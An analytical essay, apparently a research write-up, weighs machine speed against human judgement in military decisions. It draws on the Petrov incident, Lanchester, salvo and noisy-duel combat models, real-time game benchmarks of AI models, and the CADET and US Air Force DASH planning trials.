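The usual example of human judgement correcting a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow one night in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. As Scharre told the story to 80,000 Hours, Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and that much such technology didn't work. He also thought that an American first strike would use far more than five missiles. He called the ground radars, whose operators saw nothing. Petrov later said he had thought the chances that the attack was real were about even, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight glinting off clouds had set off the false alarm.

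Whether a fixed rule would have stopped the alarm depends on the rule. A rule to report an attack whenever the satellites detected a launch would have passed the alarm to leaders who had minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A rule to report an attack only if the radars confirmed it would have stopped the alarm, as Petrov did. But somebody would have had to think of the second rule beforehand and accept the delay, since the radars could detect missiles only once they came over the horizon. Petrov could use knowledge of the world that nobody had written into the procedure.

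Some invented figures show how much such knowledge can matter. If the chance of a real attack on any night was 1 in 10,000, and the new system gave a false alarm one night in 1,000, about ten alarms out of eleven would be false, even if the satellites never missed an attack. If only one real attack in 100 started with five missiles, while half of all false alarms showed five, the odds against a real attack would rise from 10:1 to 500:1 once Petrov saw five missiles.

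All of this is prediction, and a machine with the right figures could do the same calculation. Petrov needed judgement because he was much less certain than the calculation suggests. If the chances of a real attack really were even, he was right to call the alarm false only if reporting an imaginary attack would be worse than missing a real one. He had good reason to think it would be, because both superpowers had built their arsenals to survive a first strike and still retaliate, whereas nobody could take back a retaliation against an attack that had never happened.

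One case cannot show that people generally judge better than machines. Petrov and the Israeli general reasoned similarly, each asking whether the behaviour he saw made sense. Petrov correctly rejected the hostile explanation as implausible, while the general wrongly rejected the innocent one. Petrov himself estimated that he had an even chance of being wrong. People also remember his case because it ended well. A proper comparison would need a record of many alarms, including those that officers wrongly believed, and the decisions a machine would have made with the same information.

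### The same deadline for both

A fair test gives the person and the machine the same amount of time, because a deadline can make the less accurate machine the better choice, as with the missile 20 seconds from a ship. Suppose a person identifies aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time when given 20 seconds and 95 percent when given 5 minutes, while a machine gets 85 percent right almost at once. An evaluator who gives people 5 minutes will find the machine worse, even though it is more accurate than a person who has only the 20 seconds available in combat.

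How much hurrying worsens people's decisions depends on their experience. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes a study of fire commanders who made more than 80 percent of their decisions in under a minute. They reported that they did not compare options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a typical response, imagined carrying it out and went ahead unless they saw a problem. Officers on Aegis cruisers handled real air-defence incidents in much the same way, and compared options less than 5 percent of the time.

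This explains how experts can decide so quickly, but it does not show that they decide well. Most tasks in this kind of research have no right answer, so the researchers treat the experts' own strategies as the standard. In chess, however, stronger players can rate the moves. Klein and his colleagues gave four positions to 16 skilled players and recorded the first move each player mentioned for each position. Grandmasters had rated only 20 of the 124 legal moves as acceptable, about one in six. Of the 64 first moves, 41 were acceptable, almost two thirds. A skilled player's first idea is therefore much better than a random legal move, but it is still unacceptable about a third of the time.

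In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared the quality of chess moves in games at normal speed and in blitz, which gives each player about five minutes for the whole game. Other researchers have cited the study as evidence that a strict time limit does little harm to experts. Weaker players may suffer more. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that they were more vulnerable in short-term tactics than in long-term strategy, especially under time pressure.

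Later results suggest that experts are less immune to time pressure. In online and world championship chess, skill differences predict the result less well as time limits shorten. Silicon Canals describes a 2026 study of 20 grandmasters, including seven world champions, which found that serious time pressure made them more likely to blunder. It also mentions research on about 200 million online moves, in which extra time improved play and masters sometimes gained more from it than less experienced players.

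According to Neuroscience News, professionals who take longer over a move tend to play worse ones, even when a computer rates the positions as equally difficult. Although this seems to contradict the studies of time pressure, it doesn't mean that hurrying the players would help. They choose how long to think, and they think longest when they don't recognise what to do. An officer facing a missile has a deadline whether or not they recognise the situation, so the studies of time pressure are the better guide.

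Chess leaves out much of what makes war difficult, including fear, missing information and the possibility of killing the wrong people. Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure make military decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. He analyses these risks but does not measure them. If he is right, tests on calm officers overstate how well they would decide in battle.

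Militaries can sometimes also extend the deadline. Scharre suggested to 80,000 Hours that automation could detect a nuclear launch faster and provide more reliable information, leaving leaders more time to decide. In the aircraft example, a faster sensor that gave the person 5 minutes instead of 20 seconds would raise their accuracy from 80 to 95 percent, and they would then do better than the machine.

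## When speed makes up for error: three models of combat

The third premise of the speed argument is that in some fights the gain in speed outweighs the loss of quality. Analysts have three standard models for comparing the two. Lanchester's square law describes forces that shoot at each other continuously, where speed means the rate of fire. The salvo model describes fleets that launch missiles in volleys, where speed means striking before the enemy does. The noisy duel describes two opponents with one shot each, where speed means shooting early instead of waiting for a better shot.

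All three models represent a bad decision only as a lower chance of hitting, and a quick decision only as an earlier or more frequent shot. This simplification makes it possible to calculate how much accuracy a faster side can give up and still win.

### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published his equations during the First World War. A US Navy lieutenant, J. V. Chase, had worked out a version for warships in 1902, but the Navy kept his paper secret until 1972, according to Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*. The model assumes that all units on a side are identical, that each can shoot at any enemy unit, and that units switch to a new target as soon as they destroy the last one. If each of *R* red units destroys *r* green units a minute, and each of *G* green units destroys *g* red ones, the two sides shrink at these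 rates:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

A unit's effectiveness, *r* or *g*, is its shots per minute times the chance that a shot destroys its target, so a unit that fires twice as often can be half as accurate and do the same damage.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays the same throughout the battle, where *R* and *G* are the number of units on each side and *r* and *g* are the effectiveness of each unit. The side that starts with the larger of *rR*² and *gG*² therefore wins. Numbers count more than effectiveness because an extra unit adds to its side's fire and also gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

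Suppose 100 fast units fight 100 slow ones. Each fast unit fires 6 shots a minute with a hit chance of 0.3, so it destroys 1.8 enemies a minute. Each slow unit fires 2 shots a minute with a hit chance of 0.8, so it destroys 1.6. By the formula for survivors in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026), the fast side destroys the slow side and has about 33 units left (100 × √(1 − 1.6/1.8)). Because it fires three times as often, the fast side would win with any hit chance above a third of the slow side's, or about 0.27.

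That result assumes nobody runs out of ammunition. If every unit has only three rounds, the fast side fires its last after 30 seconds, when it has about 48 units left against 37. Each slow unit has fired only once and has two rounds left. At a hit chance of 0.8, those 74 rounds are enough to destroy 59 units, so the slow side can destroy all 48 if they cannot get away. The fast side could not have destroyed the whole enemy force even if nobody had shot back, because its 300 rounds at a hit chance of 0.3 make only 90 hits. It would need a hit chance of about 0.37 to finish ahead.

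Even with unlimited ammunition, small changes could reverse the fast side's win. Its units are only 12.5 percent more effective than the enemy's, and the square law turns this small advantage into 33 survivors. The fast side would lose if the slow side had seven more units. It would also lose if it wasted more than a ninth of its shots on wrecks, a likely mistake for a machine that cannot tell a burnt-out tank from a working one.

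In a fight between one fast unit and one slow unit, the same figures give the fast unit only a slight advantage. *Stochastic Duels* compares kill probability with rate of fire for two opponents who shoot at random intervals until one is dead. If each unit's chance of firing stays constant over time, the fast one wins with probability 1.8/(1.8 + 1.6), or 53 percent. A free first shot would raise that to 67 percent. But if the slow unit gets the free shot, its chance of winning rises from 47 to 89 percent. Surprise is therefore worth more to the accurate side, because it seldom needs a second shot.

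Under the square law, an army can also benefit from moving faster. In one of MacKay's examples, the green side has half as many units as the red side, but each is three times as effective. Red wins a single large battle. If green fights the red force in two equal halves, one after the other, green wins with nearly 60 percent of its units left. By the same formula, an army as large as its enemy could be half as effective per unit and still break even if it fought the enemy's halves in turn. This advantage depends on tempo, because the army must finish the first fight and reach the second before the halves can join up, and the equations do not cover how it would do that.

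Lanchester's equations describe land battles rather poorly. MacKay reports that they do not fit the 1943 tank battle of Kursk very well, which he thinks is unsurprising because few people keep accurate records in the constant slaughter that the model assumes. When researchers let the exponents vary, they found very different best-fitting values for different battles. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the mismatch to chance. Hughes also gives two reasons for it. Defenders on land shelter behind terrain, and gunfire often wins by pinning the enemy down without killing many of them. He thinks the equations suit naval gun battles much better, because there is no terrain to hide behind at sea and fleets win by putting ships out of action.

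### The first salvo

Guns wear a fleet down gradually, but a salvo of missiles can disable several ships at once. Larger blows help the weaker fleet. In 1905 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer, published tables of a battle between a fleet with a strength of 1,000 and one with 500, in which each salvo did damage equal to a tenth of the firing fleet's remaining strength. The stronger fleet won with 841 left, compared with 866 if fire had been continuous. Larger salvos would leave it with even less, because the weaker fleet does more damage before it is destroyed. Chase had already concluded from this that a fleet with inferior guns should use its torpedoes, or even ram the enemy, as early as possible.

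By 1942 an aircraft carrier's air wing could disable about one enemy carrier in a single attack. Hughes works through a battle in which three carriers face two. If the three attack first, they disable both opponents and lose nothing. If the two attack first, they disable two opponents, and the remaining one can no longer win. If both sides attack at the same time, the larger force wins but has only one carrier left. *The salvo combat model with a sequential exchange of fire* (Armstrong, 2014) applies a later version of the model to the Battle of the Coral Sea. Its results suggest that attacking first would have helped the American force more than an extra carrier.

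Hughes extended the model to missiles. When *A* ships fire at *B* ships, the number they put out of action is

Δ*B* = (*αA* − *b*₃*B*)/*b*₁

Here *α* is the number of accurate missiles each attacker fires, *b*₃ is the number each defender can stop, and *b*₁ is the number of hits needed to disable a defender. Hughes counts disabled ships rather than sunk ones because a disabled ship is no longer a threat in the battle, and sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it.

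Suppose each side has four ships with four missiles each, two hits disable a ship, and neither side has defences. A side that strikes first with a hit chance of 0.5 scores 8 hits with its 16 missiles, which disables all four enemy ships and prevents a reply. With a hit chance of 0.3, it scores 4.8 hits and disables 2.4 ships. The enemy's remaining 1.6 ships then reply with a hit chance of 0.9 and disable 2.9, leaving the first striker with 1.1 ships to the enemy's 1.6. (The fractions are averages, and a damaged ship counts as part of a ship.) Striking first still helped, because the less accurate side would have lost all four ships if both sides had fired at once.

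Speed therefore decides this exchange only above a threshold of quality. If the first striker has a hit chance of *p*, the other side replies with a hit chance of *q*, and each ship carries *m* times as many missiles as it takes to disable one, the first striker finishes ahead when

*p* > *q*/(1 + *mq*)

In the example *m* is 2 and *q* is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.32. The first striker can be just over a third as accurate as its enemy and still come out level, which is a strong argument for speed. If every ship carried eight missiles, the threshold would fall to 0.20. If each ship could take four hits instead of two, it would rise to 0.47. A fast, inaccurate force therefore does best when ships are fragile and carry many missiles. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, calls such situations unstable, meaning that the side with more combat power no longer wins reliably.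 Instability also gives both sides a reason to shoot first in a crisis.

The averages make a first strike look safer than it is. Armstrong's *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* added chance to the model and found that the average number of surviving ships can be highly misleading about the likely outcome. In the example, a hit chance of 0.5 gives, on average, just enough hits to disable four ships if none are wasted. If the attacker aims four missiles at each ship, each has a 69 percent chance of being hit at least twice, which is enough to disable it, but the chance of disabling all four is only 22 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require a hit chance of about 0.8. A force that can't survive even a weak reply therefore needs to be accurate as well as fast.

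Accuracy matters even more when the target can shoot missiles down. Cowden's *Distributed Maritime Operations* compares two fleets of six ships. Each ship carries eight missiles and can stop six, and it takes an average of 2.64 hits to disable a ship. If one fleet strikes first with 48 accurate missiles, the defenders stop 36 and the other 12 disable 4.5 ships. The survivors have too few missiles to get through the first striker's defences, so the strike is decisive even though it doesn't disable every ship. If only 90 percent of the missiles are accurate, about 7 get through instead of 12, so a 10 percent loss of accuracy reduces the damage by 40 percent, and at 75 percent accuracy none get through.

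Cowden also gives an example of a first strike that fails because it is too small. Three ships fire first at a concentrated fleet of six, which stops all 24 missiles. The fleet then fires 48 missiles back. The three ships can stop only 18, and the other 30 are more than enough to disable them all. The three ships fired first but did no damage, so they did not "fire effectively first", as American naval tacticians put it.

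Firing first also requires finding the enemy first, which Cowden thinks matters more than whether a fleet is concentrated or spread out. Software that finds ships sooner could win a battle by itself. Software that only cuts a minute from the decision to launch would matter if the fleets found each other at almost the same time, but a fleet with an hour's warning can use that minute to check its targets.

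The missile version of the model has less evidence behind it than the older ones. According to Hughes, a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall showed that a simple model can reproduce past naval battles if the analyst knows which ships fought, when they opened fire and how often they hit. Without that information, no model, however detailed, could predict the result. Cowden calls the equations "analytical tools, not predictive ones" and notes that six bombs sank four carriers at Midway, while five kamikaze aircraft failed to sink one destroyer at Okinawa. During naval operations in the Red Sea, the Center for Maritime Strategy observed that nobody had yet attempted a mass missile salvo against a naval force.

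### The noisy duel

In the first two models, a side that is ready to shoot has no reason to wait. But a later shot is often better, because the target is closer or the sensors have had more time to identify it. The mathematician David Blackwell and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation studied this problem in the late 1940s. They imagined two people walking towards each other, each with one bullet. Anyone who missed had to keep walking. Blackwell recalls in AYE Conference's *Activity Sheet 1* that they worked out the theory in about a day.

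The duel is noisy if each player can hear the other fire. Each player's chance of hitting rises from 0 at the start to 1 when they meet, and each knows the other's chance at every moment. If one fires and misses, the other can wait until they meet and hit with certainty.

Let *p* be your hit chance at some moment and *q* your opponent's. If you fire first, you win with probability *p*. If your opponent fires first, you win if he misses, which has probability 1 − *q*. While *p* is smaller than 1 − *q*, you would rather he fired first. Once *p* is larger, he can lower your chance of winning by firing just before you do. The best moment for both players to fire is therefore when *p* + *q* first reaches 1, as *Two-Person Stochastic Duel with Energy Fuel Constraint Ammo* (2023) defines it.

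*Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019) gives an example in which Alice shoots better than Bob. When her hit chance is 0.5 and his is 0.3, she should wait, because she would win only half the time if she fired but 70 percent of the time if he did. When the chances reach 0.6 and 0.4, she wins 60 percent of the time whoever fires first, and both should shoot.

A player who fires at a hit chance of 0.3 loses 70 percent of the time. If two equally good players both wait until their hit chance is 0.5, each has an even chance of winning. A machine that can fire earlier than a person therefore gains nothing by doing so, and does much worse if its designers assume that earlier is better. People may be prone to this mistake. Open Yale Courses uses the duel to teach pre-emption, and its lecture summary mentions two biases found in Americans, overconfidence and overvaluing being proactive.

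A machine can still benefit from speed if it uses the time it saves to aim. Suppose the machine's hit chance at time *t* is *t* and the person's is *t*², where *t* runs from 0 to 1. At the halfway point, the machine would hit half the time and the person a quarter of the time. The two hit chances add up to 1 when *t* is about 0.62, which is when each side should fire, so the machine wins 62 percent of the time. It fires no sooner than the person, but its shot is more likely to hit.

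Extra ammunition makes it worthwhile to fire earlier, when a shot is less likely to hit. *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions* (2007) gives each player several shots. Suppose two players are equally accurate, but one has two shots and the other has one. If the player with two shots fires at a hit chance of *a* and misses, each player has one shot left, and he wins half the time from there. His chance of winning is therefore *a* + (1 − *a*)/2. If his opponent fires first at the same hit chance, he wins with probability 1 − *a*. These probabilities are equal when *a* is 1/3, so he should fire his first shot then, and he wins two thirds of the time. Repeating the calculation for three shots each puts the first shot at a hit chance of 1/6.

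Haste also does less harm if the enemy doesn't notice a miss. Yanovskaya's *Duel* gives the payoffs for a silent version, in which players do not know whether the other has fired. A player whose opponent has missed therefore doesn't know that it is safe to wait. If both players are equally accurate, the best strategy is to fire at a random moment, but never before the hit chance reaches 1/3. Against an opponent who plays this way, a player who fires when the hit chance is 0.3 wins 30 percent of the time, loses 35 percent and draws the rest. Firing that early is still a mistake, but a much smaller one than in the noisy duel. The silent duel is a better model for a small drone that crashes unseen than for a missile launch that shows up on every radar in the area.

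In war one side may also see the other first. In *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty*, Red can see Blue from the start, while Blue detects Red at some random distance and Red never learns when he has been detected. Red has a reason to wait for a better shot while Blue cannot see him, but each step closer makes it more likely that Blue has already detected him.

### When haste pays

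In the models, speed is better for a force that attacks with thousands of cheap drones and can reach the enemy's launchers before they fire. It has so much ammunition that a miss matters little, and every launcher it destroys weakens the enemy's reply. Patience is better for a submarine captain who has few torpedoes and gives away her position when she fires. The same ship can face both situations in a day, since it may begin a battle with full magazines and end it with two missiles left.

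Faster decisions also have to produce faster shooting, and Amdahl's law limits how much they can. In the Lanchester example, the fast side fires every 10 seconds and the slow side every 30, so if their weapons are the same, the slow side must spend at least 20 seconds on each decision. If loading took 25 seconds and deciding only 5, a machine that decided instantly would fire 2.4 shots a minute instead of 2, and it would need a hit chance of 0.67 to match a person with a hit chance of 0.8.

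The mistakes must also do little harm. The three models often understate that harm, because in them a shot either hits the enemy or does nothing. MacKay mentions that the Lanchester equations can include friendly fire. If the fast side's machines sometimes mistake their own units for the enemy, one such hit in every 30 shots cancels the fast side's whole advantage in the 100-against-100 battle. At that rate, each fast unit destroys 0.2 friendly units a minute, on top of the 1.6 that each slow unit destroys, which makes the fight even. A machine with poor aim can therefore win a battle that a machine with slightly better aim but poor identification would lose.

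### Civilians, deception, politics and learning

The models include only the two sides, so they leave out harm to bystanders. In the 100-against-100 battle, the fast side fires about 333 shots to destroy its enemy, and about 233 of them miss. The slow side misses about 17 times before it is destroyed. In an empty desert the difference hardly matters, but in a town 233 stray rounds could kill many people. A commander who counts those deaths as a loss may prefer the slower force even though it would lose the battle, or may refuse to fight there.

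Deception can reverse the advantage of striking first. Suppose the four ships in the salvo example have four identical-looking decoys beside them. The first striker divides its 16 missiles among eight targets, so only 8 go to real ships. With a hit chance of 0.5, they disable two ships instead of four. The remaining two fire back with a hit chance of 0.9 and leave the first striker with less than half a ship. If the first striker had waited long enough to recognise the decoys, it could have disabled all four ships, provided the enemy did not fire in the meantime. Hughes added terms for decoys, scouting and the defenders' alertness to a fuller version of his model, but someone has to guess their values before the battle.

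None of the three models includes politics. Lanchester's equations run until one side has nothing left, and the fast side counts as the winner even though it has lost two thirds of its force. A government might consider such a victory a disaster, and might have stopped the fighting much earlier. In the duel, the players cannot both choose to put their guns away.

The models also keep each side's skill fixed, but armies learn between battles and sometimes during them. The fast side in the Lanchester example wins with a hit chance of 0.3. If the enemy learns to hide or dodge well enough to reduce that to 0.26, the fast side will lose the next battle between equal numbers, even though its machines fire as quickly as before.

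## Experiments that set speed against quality

The combat models show how much less accurate a faster side can be and still win, but they assume each side's speed and accuracy, which experiments can measure. In the cleanest experiments, a machine plays the same game twice, once with the clock stopped while it works out each move and once with the clock running. If it scores worse with the clock running, its slowness is probably the reason.

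### Stopping the clock

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested speed against quality in six kinds of simple video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. It compared GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that only scores a list of permitted actions and took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each response. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, compared with 13.5 for Jev.

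Jev usually made the worse decisions and still came out ahead, so the situation Work asked about can occur. But Jev's score of 13.5 was also poor, and more speed alone would not have raised it much. Among the ten models that answered within a second, the faster ones did not score higher. The fastest took a quarter of a second and scored 7.4, while the highest-scoring took 0.8 seconds and scored 16.6.

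In most of these games nobody benefits from a slow player's mistakes, but opponents do in *ROAR* (2026), a test built on multiplayer shooting games. GPT-5.4's score in competitive matches fell from 0.54 when players took turns to 0.33 in real time, while two much smaller models, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-4 E4B, held steady or improved slightly. This was probably because their strongest opponents played worse, not because the small models played better.

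*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in a wargame on a hexagonal map, where neither side could see everything. With unlimited time, a version of the Kimi-K2 model that reasons at length won all its matches, while a version that answers directly won 14 percent. In real time, the faster models that answer directly tended to beat those that reason at length.

A small program built for one task can be both faster and better at it than a large general one, and many automated weapons also have only one task. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) compared general language models with a tiny model specialised for the shooting game DOOM, which answered in 29 milliseconds. In one test, each decision covered 571 milliseconds of play, and GPT-4o-mini took only slightly longer than that to answer, at 620 milliseconds. It survived nearly as long as the tiny model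 but killed no enemies, while the tiny model killed ten. Most of that difference probably came from skill rather than speed, though GPT-4o-mini was an old model by then.

### How soon a right answer goes out of date

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) calculates how much a delay lowers a model's score. In one task, the model must tell a call centre's recorder to pause while a customer reads out card details. The software applies the model's latest answer until a new one arrives, and the score is the share of time during which the applied answer is correct.

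Suppose the right decision changes every *T* seconds, a machine needs *L* seconds to respond, and a share *u* of its answers fit the situation it was looking at. After each change, its old answer stays in force for *L* seconds. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the machine is right for about this share of the time:

*u*(1 − *L*/*T*)

A machine that always finds the right answer but takes 5 seconds to do so is therefore right only half the time if the situation changes every 10 seconds. A machine that answers at once and is right 62 percent of the time does better. The slow machine overtakes it when the changes are more than about 13 seconds apart, and is right 92 percent of the time when they are a minute apart.

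The measured results resemble this example. OpenAI's Astra model, on a low reasoning setting, gave the right decision 99.9 percent of the time when delay didn't count, but had the right decision in force only 49.5 percent of the time when delay counted. Jev's score fell only from 62.4 to 58.5 percent, because it answered in 0.23 seconds. These scores are averages over tests in which new information arrived at intervals ranging from half a second to 8 seconds.

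Much military work moves more slowly than that. If a staff takes 20 minutes to revise a plan, the plan is out of date about 6 percent of the time when the situation changes every six hours, and a third of the time when it changes every hour. An enemy can also shorten *T* on purpose. Boyd's idea of getting inside an opponent's loop amounts to making *T* smaller than *L*.

The formula gives every second of error the same weight, which is more appropriate for a call recorder than for a weapon. A ship's defence system that failed only during a 20-second attack would still have been right for 99.98 percent of the day.

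A fast machine and a slow one can also work together. When Lin and Wang let Astra correct the answers of a faster model, Perplexity Decider, the pair had the right decision in force 69.5 percent of the time, more than any single model they tested. Pan and colleagues instead used a slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, between games. It analysed the failures of a faster model, Jev, tested corrections with the clock stopped and wrote short instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, and it never had to wait for the slow model during play. Similarly, commanders write rules of engagement before a battle to tell their forces when they may shoot.

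### A little too fast

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, adjusted speed and quality in small steps by making parts of a language model calculate with 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, which makes its responses faster but worse. A 3-billion-parameter model compressed this way then played the fighting game Street Fighter against an uncompressed copy, which took 349 milliseconds per response.

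| Response time of the compressed model (milliseconds) | Matches won (percent) |
|---|---|
| 222 | 72.5 |
| 207 | 77.5 |
| 200 | 80.0 |
| 192 | 62.5 |
| 178 | 12.5 |
| 153 | 0 |

A little compression may have improved the model's results, but more made them much worse. Each pairing played 40 matches, so win rates of 72.5 and 80 percent are only three wins apart and the exact peak is uncertain. Chance cannot explain the drop from 80 to 12.5 percent, which came with a gain of just 22 milliseconds. The game carries out only about five actions a second, so a response in less than 200 milliseconds has to wait anyway, and compressing the model past that point lowered its quality without letting it act any sooner.

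Kang and colleagues also simulated trading in Nvidia and Amazon shares, where quicker agents got better prices. A model with 14 billion parameters gained 17.2 percent in a day when it took 1,302 milliseconds to respond, 23.1 percent at 801 and 26.5 percent at 713. Compressing it further made it faster but reduced its gain to 12.9 percent at 623 milliseconds and to nothing at 558. A model half that size lost money at every speed, including 3.3 percent at 619 milliseconds and 12.9 percent at 394.

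The trading test used prices from a single day, and some of the differences may be luck. For example, a slightly faster version of the smaller model lost only 7.3 percent. The researchers also chose how much better a price the faster agents got, so the test can't show how much speed helps in a real market, let alone in a battle. Together, the trading and Street Fighter tests do show that the best balance between speed and quality depends on the task. A small model that responded in about 200 milliseconds did best at Street Fighter, while a large one that took more than three times as long did best at trading.

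### The dispute over AlphaStar's clicking

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player runs an economy and commands an army with a mouse and keyboard. In January 2019 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players ten games to none. One of them then beat AlphaStar in a live game in which it had to move its view around the map as a person does.

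AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute than its opponents on average, but in battles it had bursts of more than a thousand precise actions a minute. Critics argued that it had won by moving its units in ways no human could, and that its strategy was ordinary. If they were right, the wins came more from fast execution than from fast decisions, and a person with a better way of giving orders might have had the same advantage.

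DeepMind's later version, described in *Nature* that October, had to use the camera view and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. That is 264 a minute, close to the earlier version's average, so the limit mainly removed the bursts. It still ranked above 99.8 percent of the game's ranked human players, so AlphaStar did not need superhuman clicking to beat nearly everybody. The two tests can't show how much the clicking contributed to the first ten wins, because DeepMind also changed the training and the opponents.

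### Extra moves in chess

*Chess as a Model for Modern Warfare* (Calbert and Scholz, 2004) describes how researchers at the Swedish National Defence College changed the rules of chess to study differences in the size and speed of armies. Unlike in blitz, one player could have a faster tempo than the other or see more of what was happening.

According to Ashbrook (2004), the researchers controlled what each player knew by seating the players at separate boards with a screen between them. A game leader copied each player's moves to the other board, sometimes after a delay. In one version, a player could not see the opponent's latest two moves. When both players knew little, a stronger force or better information became less useful, but a faster pace remained an advantage. ChessBase's *How about a nice game of war?* quotes one of the researchers, Kuylenstierna, as saying that "the value of superior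 tempo is much less affected" by uncertainty.

A player with two moves in a row can capture a guarded piece and withdraw before the other side recaptures, even if they know little about the rest of the board. This supports the third premise of the speed argument for confused fighting, where better information is worth less.

But the fast player got extra moves without playing any worse, whereas a military that hands decisions to a worse machine gains speed and makes more mistakes. Testing that trade-off would have required giving the extra moves to the weaker player and finding out how much weaker that player could be and still win. Each extra move in chess also changes the board at once, while an extra decision in war may have no effect until troops or supplies have moved.

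### Staff plans in minutes

Military planning allows a different comparison, because judges can rate a plan without knowing how long it took to make. CADET, software that the US Army began to fund in the 1990s, takes a commander's rough concept for an operation and works out the hundreds of supporting tasks, routes, timings and likely losses. Its developers avoided slow searches for the best possible plan so that an officer could change something and see the new plan within seconds.

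*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) tested CADET on five brigade attacks from past exercises, for which human staffs had already written plans. CADET produced each of its plans in less than two minutes. A retired officer then spent about 20 minutes checking each one and changed 2 to 3 percent of the entries. To disguise where the plans came from, the researchers added spelling mistakes to half of CADET's and tidied up half of the human ones. Nine judges, all serving or recently retired officers, graded four plans each without knowing their source.

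The human plans earned an average grade of 4.4 out of 10 and CADET's earned 4.2, where 5 meant the typical quality of the time. Kott and colleagues estimated that a human plan took about 16 person-hours and a CADET plan 0.4, a fortyfold saving. Tempo depends on elapsed time, and that saving was smaller because four or five officers had shared the human work. They took three or four hours, while the officer using CADET took a little over 20 minutes, so CADET made planning roughly ten times as fast.

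The human time was an estimate, since nobody had recorded how long the original staffs took, and the CADET time excluded the time spent entering the commander's concept. The grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so if each side received about half of the 36 gradings, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a whole grade in either direction. "Comparable quality" is a fair description, but the trial didn't prove that the plans were equally good.

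Some officers worried that a computer's plans would be simplistic and that an enemy would learn to predict them. A second trial tested this with two teams of eight officers at Fort Leavenworth, one working by hand and the other using CADET and other software. The team with software finished much faster and produced plans of similar quality, and Kott and colleagues saw no sign that it had relied on textbook solutions. The trial does not settle the matter, because it had only two teams and no enemy trying to predict their plans.

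### From DASH 1 to DASH 3

The US Air Force has run similar trials since 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. The runs had different tasks and quite different outcomes, but reports of the results often mix them up.

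The first experiment took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. Battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, ExecutiveGov reported. The Air Force said the software made them seven times as fast without adding mistakes. Since they used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

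The faulty plans came from DASH 2, in July, where the task was to choose the aircraft and weapons for a given target. Major General Robert Claude said that people came up with three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put this at 400 times as many plans per second. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the trials, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. These multiples depend heavily on what one counts, and ten plans are not ten times as useful as one if the commander can carry out only one.

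Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In an example he gave, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because the human plans also had faults. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

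Even 70 percent may be good enough if somebody checks the plans. Suppose an officer takes two minutes to check each plan and rejects every faulty one. She will check 1.4 plans on average and find a good one in about three minutes, much less than 16 minutes. If she notices only half the faults, however, about 18 percent of the plans she approves will be faulty. That is a serious possibility because Claude described the errors as subtle. Two of the companies also generated more than 6,000 solutions each for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. An officer could not check that many in the time available and would have to rely on the software's own ranking.

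DASH 3, in September 2025, was the run in which machine plans were viable more often than human ones. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of them were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best tool against human plans in general.

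The test was also hard on the human planners. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put them under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). They had about 20 pages of briefing documents to remember, and one participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had rewritten the same documents and spreadsheets so that its software could read them easily. An army would not have two weeks to do that in combat, although it could do much of it in peacetime.

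DASH 3 was a poor test of whether the tools had stopped making mistakes like the infrared one. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff announced events such as airfield closures by hand. Producing these plans is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making one instant would shorten the whole process by about 8 percent.

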